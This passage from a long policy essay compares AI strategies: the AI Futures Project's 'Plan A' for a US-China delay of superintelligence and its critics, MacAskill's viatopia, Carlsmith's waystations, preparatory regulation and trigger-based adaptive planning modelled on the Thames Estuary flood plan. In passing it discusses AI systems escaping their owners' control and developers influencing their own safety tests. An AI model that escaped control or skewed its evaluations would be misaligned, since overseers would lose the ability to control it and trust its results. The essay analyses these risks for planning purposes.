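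Neither strategy succeeded. Several states acquired nuclear weapons and deterred one another, which Einstein had considered intolerable, and nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Katzke and Bullock don't count this as existential security, because it depends on leaders behaving rationally. Eighty years without nuclear war can't settle whether deterrence is secure, since a risk of 1% a year would still leave a 45% chance of getting through them. Still, Russell wrote that "either war or civilization must end", and both have continued so far. Anyone who presents a final state as the only alternative to disaster should explain why a messier arrangement couldn't last.

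AI also differs from nuclear weapons in ways that affect these plans. An AI system might escape its owner's control, which gives a state a selfish reason to hold back that it never had with bombs. But AI has far more peaceful uses, so stopping would mean giving up more, and a thief can copy a trained model, which makes a monopoly harder to keep.

### A full plan, written as a story

Katzke and Bullock's candidates are outlines. The most detailed plan so far comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a forecast in which superintelligence leads to disaster. In July 2026 it published a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario "Plan A" because it is a recommendation and not a prediction. The proposal would slow research, force AI companies to be more transparent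 and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

AI Futures Project wrote a year-by-year story because it thinks many proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to describe a plausible world in which they succeed. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains the method, in which the writer repeatedly asks what happens next and whether each actor is doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If a country in the story keeps to a treaty even though it would benefit from cheating, the writer has to change the treaty or the story.

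The method changed Plan A. The writers wanted the two countries to agree on a pause before AI systems became better than any human programmer. They realised that a robust agreement would need technology for checking what happens inside data centres, and that much of it didn't exist. So they added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, which also changed what they recommend doing now.

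Scenario scrutiny can also show that a measure misses the main problem. Suppose a developer is two months ahead of a Chinese competitor and unsure whether its newest system is safe. A law that makes developers pay for harm may have prevented some earlier accidents, but it does little to help this developer decide whether to stop. The AI Futures Project accepts that a modest measure needn't solve everything. It recommends imagining a future in which such a measure would matter, then asking how likely that future is and how much one had to distort the story to get there.

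The fullest short account of Plan A's main steps is *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan's text.

1. AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and the next president proposes joint regulation to China. China agrees because it shares some of the same fears and is losing the race.
2. The two countries take control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories make, and track down about 98.5% of existing ones. They move the chips into data centres that both sides can inspect.
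3. In the early 2030s, companies go on training better models, but only up to a ceiling that both governments raise together. Developers publish their research methods.
4. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at about the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AI systems work in guarded data centres on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the aims people intend.
5. Around 2040, when experts are convinced that they have trustworthy systems, governments give AI the final say over such things as nuclear weapons, while people continue to decide policy. Superintelligence follows.

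Alexander gives several reasons to end the delay within a few decades. Arms control agreements tend to decay. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, for example, expired in 2026. China might use the 1.5% of chips that inspectors never found to build a dangerous system in secret, which the group estimates would take somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and methods will eventually let people train such a system on hardware that a university could afford. Delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that advanced AI might help prevent.

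The group also describes four alternatives. In Plan B, the United States sabotages rival projects to buy time. In Plan C, the leading developer uses up its head start doing safety work. Plan D is the present race. Plan S shuts down development. The group is sympathetic to Plan S but doesn't recommend it, because it expects a shutdown agreement to be unstable and hard to win support for.

### What critics said

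Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, doesn't expect Plan A to happen. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with him, report that the plan's authors put the chance of something like it at 5–20%. Even if governments adopt it, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 4–17% chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid total catastrophe.

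Much of the criticism concerns politics. One commenter on the announcement pointed out that the story depends on political leaders adopting the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028, including the idea that AI policy and rivalry with China are inseparable. The commenter also asked why the American government doesn't simply take over the AI companies, given that it has the legal means and a strong political motive.

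Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects many other responses. Some commentators expect China to reject any agreement that keeps it behind, and the United States to reject any that doesn't keep it ahead. Mowshowitz concedes that there may then be no terms both would accept, but notes that peace treaties often include concessions that looked impossible until the parties signed. That is true, though people remember the surprising treaties better than the many negotiations that failed as expected.

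Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that even if the two countries sign, monitoring can show whether a country has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rules when its leaders, technology or relative power change.

A breakdown also becomes more dangerous over time. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson points out that the plan restrains advances in software while the world's stock of computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The danger is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better successors at an accelerating rate. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase in computing power makes such an explosion about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times faster than if it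 had started without the plan. If the agreement collapsed in 2040, it would be about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have lasted a year without the plan could take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

Plan A would enforce the agreement through a threat of mutual destruction. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could easily destroy them. Davidson doubts that anyone would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China responded by destroying American data centres, China would lose its own in return, and most of its economy with them. Its computing power would also drop from about half that of the United States to a tenth, because the older chips that both countries keep in storage are mostly American. The fear of retaliation that discourages a nuclear attack would therefore discourage the punishment that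 is supposed to keep this agreement in force.

Davidson would instead start by limiting hardware and let software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but they would be very reluctant to destroy valuable chips they already had. He admits that software advances leak more easily to secret projects and may produce systems whose reasoning is harder to read. He isn't sure which version is safer, and he remains sympathetic to the plan as a whole.

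The way the scenario ends the delay also drew criticism. Richard Ngo, who helped improve the scenario before publication, wants a much slower transfer of power to AI. He also finds it hard to tell which events the writers want and which they included for realism. According to Mowshowitz, the writers would prefer a slower transfer too. This rather supports Ngo's second complaint, because a reader could easily take 2040 for the ideal date.

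Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects people working with AI on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would probably be to back off, and that people would probably press on anyway. But he also thinks attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down.

Rodriguez and Cox report that the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. This fits badly with Alexander's reasons for keeping the delay short, because treaties would still decay and hidden projects would still advance even if researchers hadn't finished. The hardest case for Plan A is one where the agreement is failing and nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. An assessment of the plan should cover what its supporters would do in that case.

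### Why start from the end

People who work on AI risk often start with a particular disaster, such as thieves stealing a model or a developer losing control of one, and each disaster suggests its own remedy. But there are many ways to fail, and all of them must be avoided. That is a reason to choose one route to success and work on it, since one is enough. Katzke and Bullock compare this to chess, where beginners often find it easier to learn one sound arrangement of pieces than to memorise every opening trap.

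The argument is weaker than it sounds, because reaching a target safely still means avoiding every disaster on the way. Choosing a target doesn't shorten the list of disasters to avoid, but it can reveal a single arrangement that deals with several of them. For example, if governments know where nearly all AI chips are and what they are being used for, they can catch reckless training, secret military projects and criminals running stolen models. Somebody who considers each disaster separately might choose three different remedies and overlook this one.

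Planning back from a final state also exposes gaps. The missing inspection technology in Plan A is the clearest example, but a planner can find others by supposing that current work succeeds. If researchers learn to align AI with any aim, somebody still has to choose the aim, and somebody has to make sure developers use the method even when it slows them down.

Finally, allies may discover that they want incompatible things. Suppose two funders both want to prevent catastrophe. One favours Plan A, and the other wants a single trusted developer to build a Leviathan before anyone else can. Both can pay to protect a model's weights from thieves. But the second funder also needs the developer to keep its research methods secret, and Plan A requires publishing them. A grant for "better security at AI companies" would hide this disagreement until somebody had to decide what to secure.

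### Three objections

Chess players can study endings because they have records of many finished games and know exactly what counts as a win. AI strategists have no completed cases to study. Even the best precedent, nuclear weapons, is incomplete because the world never reached existential security from them. Planners can still find evidence about individual steps, since inspectors have checked weapons sites and governments have restricted sales of advanced chips. But nobody has evidence that these steps together would produce a secure world, so planners should limit their confidence in any target they choose.

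Detailed plans are also fragile. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, made this case against Plan A in terms close to Popper's and Lindblom's, and *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes him at length. He argues that governments usually write strategies that leave them room to change course, while a step-by-step plan for something as broad as AI and the economy resembles the worst kinds of central planning. He prefers trial and error, except for a few risks such as engineered diseases.

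The AI Futures Project replied that the Normandy landings didn't go according to plan either, but would have been hopeless without a plan. It also argued that Plan A provides ten more years for trial and error. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the Allies had carried out other landings and knew what they were trying to capture. The argument about time is stronger, but it applies only once the agreement exists, and the agreement is a huge step that nobody can try out first.

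Some of the worry about fragility has proved justified. Within three weeks of publication, Kokotajlo was recommending that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argued that slowing American progress would also slow Chinese progress, which depends heavily on it. The details of a plan can become outdated quickly, but a plan is useful partly because its authors can see which step to change. Ryan Greenblatt, one of Plan A's authors, thinks it would still do a lot of good if governments adopted only part of it or did it badly, because inspection and transparency achieve a lot by themselves.

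Vitalik Buterin suggested a conditional plan. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance could agree in advance on triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, and become more open to a slowdown if enough of them occurred. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honour it, since people have ignored supposed red lines before.

A third objection is that the probabilities of a plan's steps multiply. If a plan needs five steps and each has a 60% chance of success, all five succeed only 8% of the time. When the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn first read Plan A, he thought that "too many low probability things have to go right". He then reconsidered and concluded that the problem was hard and that this was the best plan available.

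Mowshowitz replies that every possible future, including the one that happens, contains unlikely events. That is true, but a plan that depends on particular unlikely events is still unlikely to work, because different ones may happen instead.

There are two better replies, which the following invented numbers illustrate.

| Assumption about the five steps | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|
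| Each works 60% of the time, independently | 8% |
| Three separate five-step routes, each like the one above | 22% |
| One route, but each step has a backup that also works 60% of the time | 42% |
| Steps correlated: half the time each works 90% of the time, otherwise 30% | 30% |

One reply is that planners can prepare alternatives. Backups for individual steps help more than complete alternative routes, because a failure at one step doesn't waste the work done on the others. For instance, if negotiators can't get inspectors into data centres, they may be able to use sensors.

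The other reply is that the steps aren't independent. A single frightening accident could make leaders more willing to negotiate, pay for inspections and punish cheating. In the table's last row, each step still works 60% of the time on average, but the chance of completing all five rises from 8% to 30%.

Correlation also limits how much alternatives help. If the three routes all depend on the same political will, having three raises the chance of success from 30% to 47%, and adding a few more can't raise it much above 50%, because nearly all of them fail in the half of cases where that will is missing. A planner who relies on both replies needs at least one alternative that would work without it.

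A low chance of success doesn't by itself rule out a plan. An 8% chance of a secure world may be worth more than a guaranteed small improvement. But the planner should state the probability and know what the completed steps would be worth if the next one failed.

### How to plan backwards

The following checklist applies to a plan of any size. Even a one-page version exposes a good deal.

1. Describe the target so that an outsider could tell whether the world had reached it. Say who may train which systems, who checks, and who can change the rules.
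2. Explain what would keep it stable and whether the yearly risk would fall. Ask what people could still change if they had chosen badly.
3. Work back one step at a time. For each step, name the actor who would take it and explain why that actor would want to, given what everyone else is doing.
4. Estimate how long each step takes, and calculate when the earliest one has to begin.
5. Find the weakest step and look for a backup that doesn't depend on the same conditions.
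6. Decide what evidence would make you abandon the plan, and what you would do next.
7. See whether the intervention you are considering appears anywhere in the chain.

The colleague from the first section judged a weak transparency law by its effect on a binding international agreement. In this example, which uses invented dates, she wants the agreement in force at the start of 2033. Just before that, inspectors from each side need a trial year in the other's data centres. Installing the monitoring equipment takes the year before the trial. Before the installation, parliament needs two years to pass a law that obliges owners to register their chips and admit inspectors. Before anyone can draft this law, the government needs a year to hire people who understand data centres. The steps take five years, so hiring has to start at the beginning of 2028.

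The colleague can now judge the transparency law more precisely. The law provides the first step toward the agreement if it funds a technical office to read the companies' reports. If the reports go to a ministry with no such staff, the law does nothing for the agreement, however much the public learns from it. If she comes to believe that the agreement must be in force by 2031, the planned steps take two years too long, and she would have to take some of them at the same time or choose another target.

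### Signs of a target that does no work

Some targets don't influence the choices people make in their name. The AI Futures Project gives the example of someone calling for the democratic, multinational development of advanced AI without being able to describe what that would involve. Hardly anyone objects to such a target, because it doesn't yet require anyone to do anything.

A similar problem arises when a strategy's target comes before the final state. Many strategies aim to beat China to human-level AI, and the AI Futures Project cites the writer Gwern's question about what the winner would do next. If China can catch up a year later, the winner has to use that year for something, and a strategy without a plan for that year has no final state.

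A target is also suspect if it justifies everything its supporters were already doing. A real target should rule out some popular measures and make a few dull ones urgent, as Plan A did with inspection technology. A planner can test this by substituting a rival target, such as a Leviathan instead of a moratorium. If the recommended grants stay the same, either they all suit both targets, which is worth proving, or nobody used the target to choose them.

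The last sign is a missing step just before the end. Planners often describe the next two years in detail, with briefings, reports and new institutes, and then assume that governments will reach an agreement. That step is usually the hardest, and they would have started with it if they had planned backward.

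## Aiming at an intermediate state and keeping options open

A planner who can't confidently describe a good final state can still aim for an intermediate state that leaves several good final states within reach, instead of judging each step by itself. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, calls such a state a "viatopia", meaning roughly "by way of this place". He compares a planner aiming for one to a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but knows that a good education will help, and to lost travellers who climb to a place with a view before choosing a direction. The travellers climb to see where to go next, unlike the uphill walkers in the first section, who climbed because higher places were better.

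MacAskill offers viatopia as an alternative to both utopian planning and Popper's piecemeal engineering. He argues that past utopias have aged badly and that piecemeal engineering may encourage people to take quick gains at the expense of the long run.

The argument from past failure also applies to viatopia, though less strongly. A scholar in 1600 who listed what every society needs, whatever its long-term goal, might have included a strong king and a single church. But the scholar would probably also have listed peace, health and knowledge, which have held up better than any blueprint for an ideal society.

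### A definition and a list

MacAskill defines a viatopia as a society whose future is worth, on average, at least half as much as a guarantee of the best feasible outcome. The best feasible outcome is the one at the 99.99th percentile of all the ways the future could go, ranked from worst to best and judged from today. The probabilities involved are those that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would give. An "outcome" covers a society's whole history, so people who care about how a result comes about can count a benevolent dictator's success as a bad outcome.

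Suppose the best feasible outcome scores 100 and extinction scores 0. A society certain to reach 50 passes the test, but so does one with an even chance of 100 or extinction, even though most people would call its situation an emergency. MacAskill offers another version for people who don't think outcomes can have numerical values. It requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. The second society fails that version, so anyone who uses the concept should say which version they mean.

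Neither version helps much in choosing an intervention. To apply them, a planner would have to estimate the value of every possible future, and people look for an intermediate state because they can't do that. A pass mark is also a poor way to compare interventions. Lifting a society from 49 to 51 would create a viatopia and lifting it from 10 to 40 would not, even though the second improvement is far larger.

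The practical guidance therefore has to come from MacAskill's list of useful conditions. He starts from the political philosopher John Rawls, who gave the name "primary goods" to things such as health, freedom of thought and wealth, which rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests some equivalents for a whole society:

- material abundance;
- scientific knowledge and technological capability;
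- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other destructive competition;
- the ability to gain from trade;
- a very low risk of catastrophe.

He adds conditions that would help a society steer. The society should keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, let better arguments win over time, and make these arrangements hard to overturn. He calls the list provisional.

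A piecemeal reformer would welcome nearly everything on this list. The two approaches differ when a quick improvement closes off alternatives. Suppose a developer offers to run a country's courts, tax offices and hospitals with its AI systems for thirty years, at half the present cost. The reformer sees shorter queues and lower taxes. Someone aiming at a viatopia would also ask who could take the work back after ten years, once the officials who used to do it have left, and might insist on a shorter contract and several suppliers.

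The list suits some values better than others. Technology and coordination are as useful to a tyranny as to a democracy, so their worth depends on the conditions for steering. Those conditions favour people who think they might be wrong. A religious community that believes it already has the truth, for example, has little reason to want later generations to keep re-examining its beliefs.

*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) describes a similar conflict in its study of how different cultures could coexist after advanced AI arrives. If people and ideas cross borders too easily, one culture may absorb the rest. If they can't cross at all, people are trapped and bad customs last. Ramsahoye regards even a world of good communities that never change as a lesser moral catastrophe, because nobody would select the better ways of life. Many members of those communities would call that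 world a success. A funder who wants broad support should therefore rely most on items such as a low risk of catastrophe, which people need to pursue almost any ideal.

It is also unclear who would do the steering. One reader of the essay at Forethought objected that if "we" could have a productive discussion about where to go, we would already have had it. Another asked how AI companies and the people whose work AI may replace would agree on anything before the changes became irreversible.

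A planner can partly answer this by naming an actor for each item, as in backward planning. For example, the planner could replace "keep many futures possible", which gives nobody a task, with "the health ministry keeps enough trained staff to run the hospitals without the supplier".

### Would more reflection settle the question?

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord earlier promoted a related idea, the long reflection. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then work out what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes the Global Priorities Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, as suggesting that this might take tens of thousands of years. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as only one possible viatopia. He adds that it might not last long, because superintelligence could do an enormous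 amount of thinking quickly.

The economist Robin Hanson objects to trying to keep options open for centuries. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* reproduces his argument that many small choices tend to move together and, within a few decades, add up to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing such changes for that long would take much stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and would require a world authority with enough power to close off every option it was meant to preserve.

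This objection is weaker against a reflection that lasts a few years. But a short reflection would depend on AI to do most of the thinking, and people would have to trust it not to distort the answer. They could safely begin only after solving much of the alignment problem.

Deliberation might not produce agreement either. Philosophers dispute whether even fully rational people would come to want the same things, and Ord has accepted that some disagreements may never end. MacAskill mentions several ways to live with lasting disagreement. In the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", communities pursue different ideals and anyone may leave. Eric Drexler, a writer on future technology, argues that AI could create so much abundance that most people would care more about reaching it than about enlarging their share. Both ideas offer much more to people whose ideals concern their own lives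 than to people whose ideals include how everyone else lives.

### Waystations that people can recognise

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) applies the idea of an intermediate state to the narrower problem of avoiding loss of control of AI. Carlsmith would accept either of two final results: "victory", in which people keep control and gain the main benefits of superintelligence, or "costly non-failure", in which they keep control but give up some of those benefits. He uses "waystation" to mean any milestone that falls short of both results but is still worth planning for.

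Carlsmith compares the task to exploring a dark cave where parts of the floor are covered in slime that releases poison gas when anyone touches it. The explorers need a heat-lamp to melt the slime, a flashlight to find it, and the restraint to stand still until the way is clear. The lamp stands for progress in making AI systems safe, the flashlight for the ability to measure and forecast danger, and standing still for holding back development.

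His possible waystations include:

- a global pause in frontier AI development;
- AI systems that can safely do alignment research;
- much better tests and forecasts of danger;
- an international coalition that takes safety seriously;
- computer copies of human brains, which could think very fast while keeping human motives.

They can also form a sequence. As Carlsmith understands it, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute favour a global pause followed by work on enhancing human abilities.

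Planners would find these milestones easier to use than MacAskill's definition, because inspectors could check whether developers had paused, but nobody could tell whether a society's prospects had passed 50% of a guarantee. Carlsmith warns that people who reach a waystation must still find a path from there, and adds that with a good waystation it is clear why that path becomes much easier.

Whether to aim at an intermediate state or go straight for a final one depends largely on what people would learn along the way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are two possible final states, X and Y, and that one is worth 100 and the other 20, but nobody yet knows which. Reaching neither is worth nothing. A campaign for X has a 40% chance of success. A campaign for a global pause has a 50% chance, and after a pause people would have a 60% chance of reaching whichever state they chose.

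| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Go straight for X | 0.4 × 60 = 24 |
| Pause, find out which state is better, then go there | 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30 |
| Pause, learn nothing, then pick one | 0.5 × 0.6 × 60 = 18 |

The pause is better than aiming directly for an end state only if people use it to learn which state to aim for. If they learn nothing, the pause only adds a step that can fail. A planner who is already more than about 69% sure that X is the better state should aim for it directly, even if a pause would remove all doubt.

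### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, turn the idea of keeping options open into advice for governments. They work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while rapidly building the ability to regulate well later. Their argument concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It rests on four assumptions:

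1. Developers have a real chance of building transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society should handle them.
3. A technology with such important military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology arrives.

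The fourth assumption explains why Winter and Bullock reject leaving AI to the market. If a government could create a competent regulator in a month, it could safely wait for the danger to become clear.

They would start by having companies publish what they can without giving away trade secrets and send more sensitive facts, such as safety test results, to a government office. Auditors would later check whether the companies' precautions were adequate and being followed. Employees who reported a serious danger would have legal protection even if nobody had broken a law. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

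Governments would also hire more experts than they need now, so they have people to spare in a crisis. They might keep a reserve corps of specialists from private companies. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little.

Finally, legislators would write flexible laws. Some rules would take effect only when a stated condition was met, and agencies would keep technical definitions up to date. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and changing that threshold would have taken a new law. Months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model.

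Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out wider emergency powers, because a government could use them to punish its opponents or entrench itself.

Their main argument against detailed early regulation is that governments predict technology badly. They contrast America's hands-off treatment of the early internet, which they think was right in hindsight, with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress passed the Act to deal with home taping, but the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. Two selected examples can't show how often early laws fail. The Act's failure also supports laws that agencies can update more than it supports having no restrictions. And the lack of a law on dangerous AI might do far more damage than an obsolete law on home taping.

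Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would cost taxpayers money but place only negligible burdens on innovation. They would accept almost unlimited public spending, since even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing could be worth its price if it had a 5% chance of helping the transition go well. This reasoning works only if a failed measure does no harm. Winter and Bullock limit the argument to measures likely to do more good than harm, so a government still has to judge whether a measure meets that condition before funding it.

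Some of the downsides would also go beyond government spending. Winter and Bullock concede that public disclosure can expose trade secrets, that audits are more burdensome than reports, and that overly broad whistleblower protections could help employees take secrets with them. Skilled people are also scarce, and a specialist a ministry hires may otherwise have tested models at a developer. These downsides are better described as small than as negligible.

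### The price of waiting

The strategy suits AI companies because they avoid heavy regulation now and might avoid it permanently. In a shorter version of the argument for the online publication AI Frontiers, Bullock (2026) expects them to benefit. If rapid progress leads to a sudden public demand for regulation, they may prefer a government that can act competently and narrowly. A policy can help both companies and the public, so the companies' support isn't evidence against it. It is more useful to ask whether anything in the policy would ever compel a government to restrict them.

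Libertarians have the opposite worry, that a government with new powers will invent problems to use them on. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. But political control can weaken an agency. A reader at AI Frontiers noted that the US Supreme Court had ruled on 29 June 2026 that members of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles much technology regulation, serve at the president's pleasure. The reader thought this would make it very difficult to build the expert staff the strategy needs.

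Waiting to regulate can also limit later options. Winter and Bullock warn that a regulatory regime, once chosen, is hard to change. A lack of regulation can be hard to change too, because companies invest and people choose careers on the assumption that it will continue. Some harms may also never cause a crisis that makes a government act. Another AI Frontiers reader gave the examples of a job applicant whom software ranks 47th instead of 12th and a loan that costs 0.4% more. Millions of such decisions could change a society, even though nobody sues over any one of them.

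Options can disappear over time. A government can control how people use a model only until somebody steals or publishes its weights, which is why Winter and Bullock want better security immediately. Supervising a handful of large developers also stops being an option as training becomes cheaper. If costs halved every year, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $3 million five years later, and far more organisations could afford one.

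The strategy may still help people with a more ambitious target. Winter and Bullock argue that those who want a treaty or a moratorium should support it because their preferred measures have no realistic chance of passing soon. The colleague from the first section, who wants an international agreement with inspections, would probably agree at first, since the technical office she needs is on their list. But her plan later requires a law that makes owners register their chips, and legislators who have accepted the advice to avoid heavy regulation may tell her it is too early.

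Bullock admits that he can't promise agreement on when AI has become advanced enough to make regulation urgent. Without a rule for deciding this, officials can keep delaying regulation by asking for another report.

### Deciding in advance when to switch

People who manage rivers and coasts have a similar problem. They know the sea will rise, but not how fast. If they build new defences too early, they may waste billions, but if they build too late, people may drown.

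*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for planning under this kind of uncertainty. Every action has a tipping point, the conditions under which it no longer meets the plan's objectives. The date when those conditions arrive is the action's sell-by date. A sea wall might last sixty years if the water rises slowly but only forty if it rises fast. A pathway is a sequence of actions in which each one takes over when the previous one reaches its tipping point.

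Planners draw the pathways like a metro map, with stations where they can change lines. In one example from the paper, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and the planners have four possible replacements. Actions A and D would work for the whole century in every scenario. Action B would last only about five more years. Action C would last the century unless one scenario came true, in which case the planners would have to switch to A, B or D. They might reasonably choose C if it is cheap and somebody watches for that scenario.

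The plan specifies signposts, which are pieces of information that planners track, and triggers, which are the values at which they must take a prearranged action. Planners also separate actions they must take now, steps they must take now to keep a later action possible, and actions that can wait for a trigger.

Haasnoot and colleagues illustrated the method with a simplified study of the Rhine delta in the Netherlands, which can't show that the method works in practice. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the Environment Agency published in 2012 to protect London and the estuary from tidal floods, offers better evidence. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the agency's review of the plan's first decade, reports that the defences protected 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion. The defences include 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and the Thames Barrier, a row of gates that the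 agency closes to block dangerous tides.

The fact sheet *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists the plan's thresholds. An "extreme tide" here means a water level with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year, and heights are measured from the national reference level.

| What the agency tracks | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Closures of the Thames Barrier | 50 a year on average | Raise the defences upstream by 0.5 metres, in each of two phases |
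| Extreme tide at Southend | 5.24 metres | Raise the defences downstream by 0.3 or 0.6 metres |
| Extreme tide at the barrier | 6.5 metres | Upgrade or replace the barrier, and raise the downstream defences by another 1 to 1.5 metres |

The responses have to be complete before the water reaches the threshold. Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, explain how the planners worked out when to decide:

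decision date = expected date of reaching the threshold − lead time − margin for error

The lead time covers planning as well as construction. The agency expects the barrier's threshold to be reached in 2070 and allows thirty years, so it must choose a replacement or upgrade by 2040.

The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The updates change the dates of the new defences but not their heights. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes the first full revision, which moved the deadline for raising the upstream defences from 2065 to 2050. The agency also moved the deadline for choosing the future barrier from 2050 to 2040 to allow more time for planning and approval, although the barrier is still due in 2070. It increased the planning time for the downstream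 defences from five years to between ten and fifteen. People who write triggers for other plans will probably underestimate lead times too.

The plan has also avoided a false alarm. The agency closed the barrier fifty times between mid-2013 and mid-2014, but that winter's storms didn't trigger the response because the threshold is an average and only two other years had seen more than ten closures. Using an average prevents overreaction, but it also delays the response to a real change. Ramsbottom and Reeder warned that measurements might reveal a change too late, and advised planners to stay in close touch with the scientists who forecast it.

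The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the future barrier. To keep them all open, the agency needs rights to the land for every option until it chooses one, in an estuary where land is in great demand. But four of the seven have very similar balances of costs and benefits, so choosing today would bring little advantage.

Some critics still think the plan waits too long. In *Before the flood*, the hydrologist Hannah Cloke criticises the plan's "wait-and-see attitude" and points out that the existing barrier took 31 years to build after the flood of 1953. If its successor took as long after a decision in 2040, it would open in 2071, a year late, so the 2040 deadline leaves no margin for error.

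### Two triggers for an AI policy

This method is harder to apply to AI than to sea level, because a developer can influence the results of its own tests and AI systems can gain important abilities within months. The sea at Southend rose by an average of only 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. A trigger for AI therefore needs an independent measurement, an early start and a named actor who must respond.

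All numbers in the following example are invented. A government worries that AI might speed up AI research until nobody outside AI companies can test new systems in time. It also worries that training might become so cheap that supervising a few developers no longer protects anyone.

| | AI research speeds up | Dangerous models get cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Signpost | Yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed test score | Cost of training a model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon |
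| Value today | Fourfold | $320 million |
| Threshold | Sixteenfold | $10 million |
| Response due by then | Licences for the largest training runs, with a power to halt them | Screening of all orders for DNA, and stocks of masks and air filters |
| Lead time | 18 months | 36 months |
| Time to threshold, expected pace | 24 months | 60 months |
| Time to threshold, fast pace | 16 months | 45 months |
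| Latest start, expected pace | In 6 months | In 24 months |
| Latest start, fast pace | 2 months ago | In 9 months |

At the expected pace, the first signpost doubles every year and the second halves every year. At the fast pace, the first doubles in eight months and the second halves in nine.

The first column shows that if progress is fast, the government has already missed the latest safe date to start. But it can shorten the lead time by hiring licensing staff and passing a law now whose licensing rules stay dormant. If this reduces the lead time to six months, the latest safe date under fast progress moves to ten months from now. The preparation that Winter and Bullock recommend would therefore give the government an extra year.

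The two triggers might then read:

1. If the computing power needed to reach the fixed score falls more than ninefold in a year at either of the two leading developers, the licensing rules take effect six months later unless parliament votes to delay them. The licensing office needs those six months to examine the first applications.
2. If the government's technical office estimates that training the dangerous model would cost less than $160 million, the health ministry must start the protective programme. It needs one year to write the screening rules and two more to equip suppliers and fill the stores.

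The thresholds are sixteenfold and $10 million, but the triggers are set earlier to leave enough time even at the fast pace. The default in the first trigger also helps answer Mowshowitz's question about why anyone would honour such an agreement, because politicians who want to ignore the warning have to vote to do so in public.

The first trigger would fail if developers hid their efficiency gains, so it needs auditors and protection for whistleblowers. A single discovery could make the second fail. If a new method cut the cost from $320 million to $20 million overnight, the threshold might be only nine months away, but the response would still take three years. The government should therefore start the slowest parts of the protective programme, such as ordering masks and filters, without waiting for the trigger.

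## Choosing when people disagree about the goal

The government with the two triggers knew which dangers it wanted to prevent, but funders or ministries that must choose an intervention together often want different futures.

### Three kinds of disagreement

People who want different end states sometimes support the same direction. Bullock describes two camps in AI policy. One wants "permissionless innovation", with governments enforcing existing laws and helping the industry regulate itself. The other wants heavy restrictions on the most advanced models until developers can show their systems are safe. Both camps could vote to protect employees who report a serious danger. Supporters of permissionless innovation could expect customers and courts to punish a careless company once the facts were public, while supporters of restrictions could expect the reports to strengthen their case.

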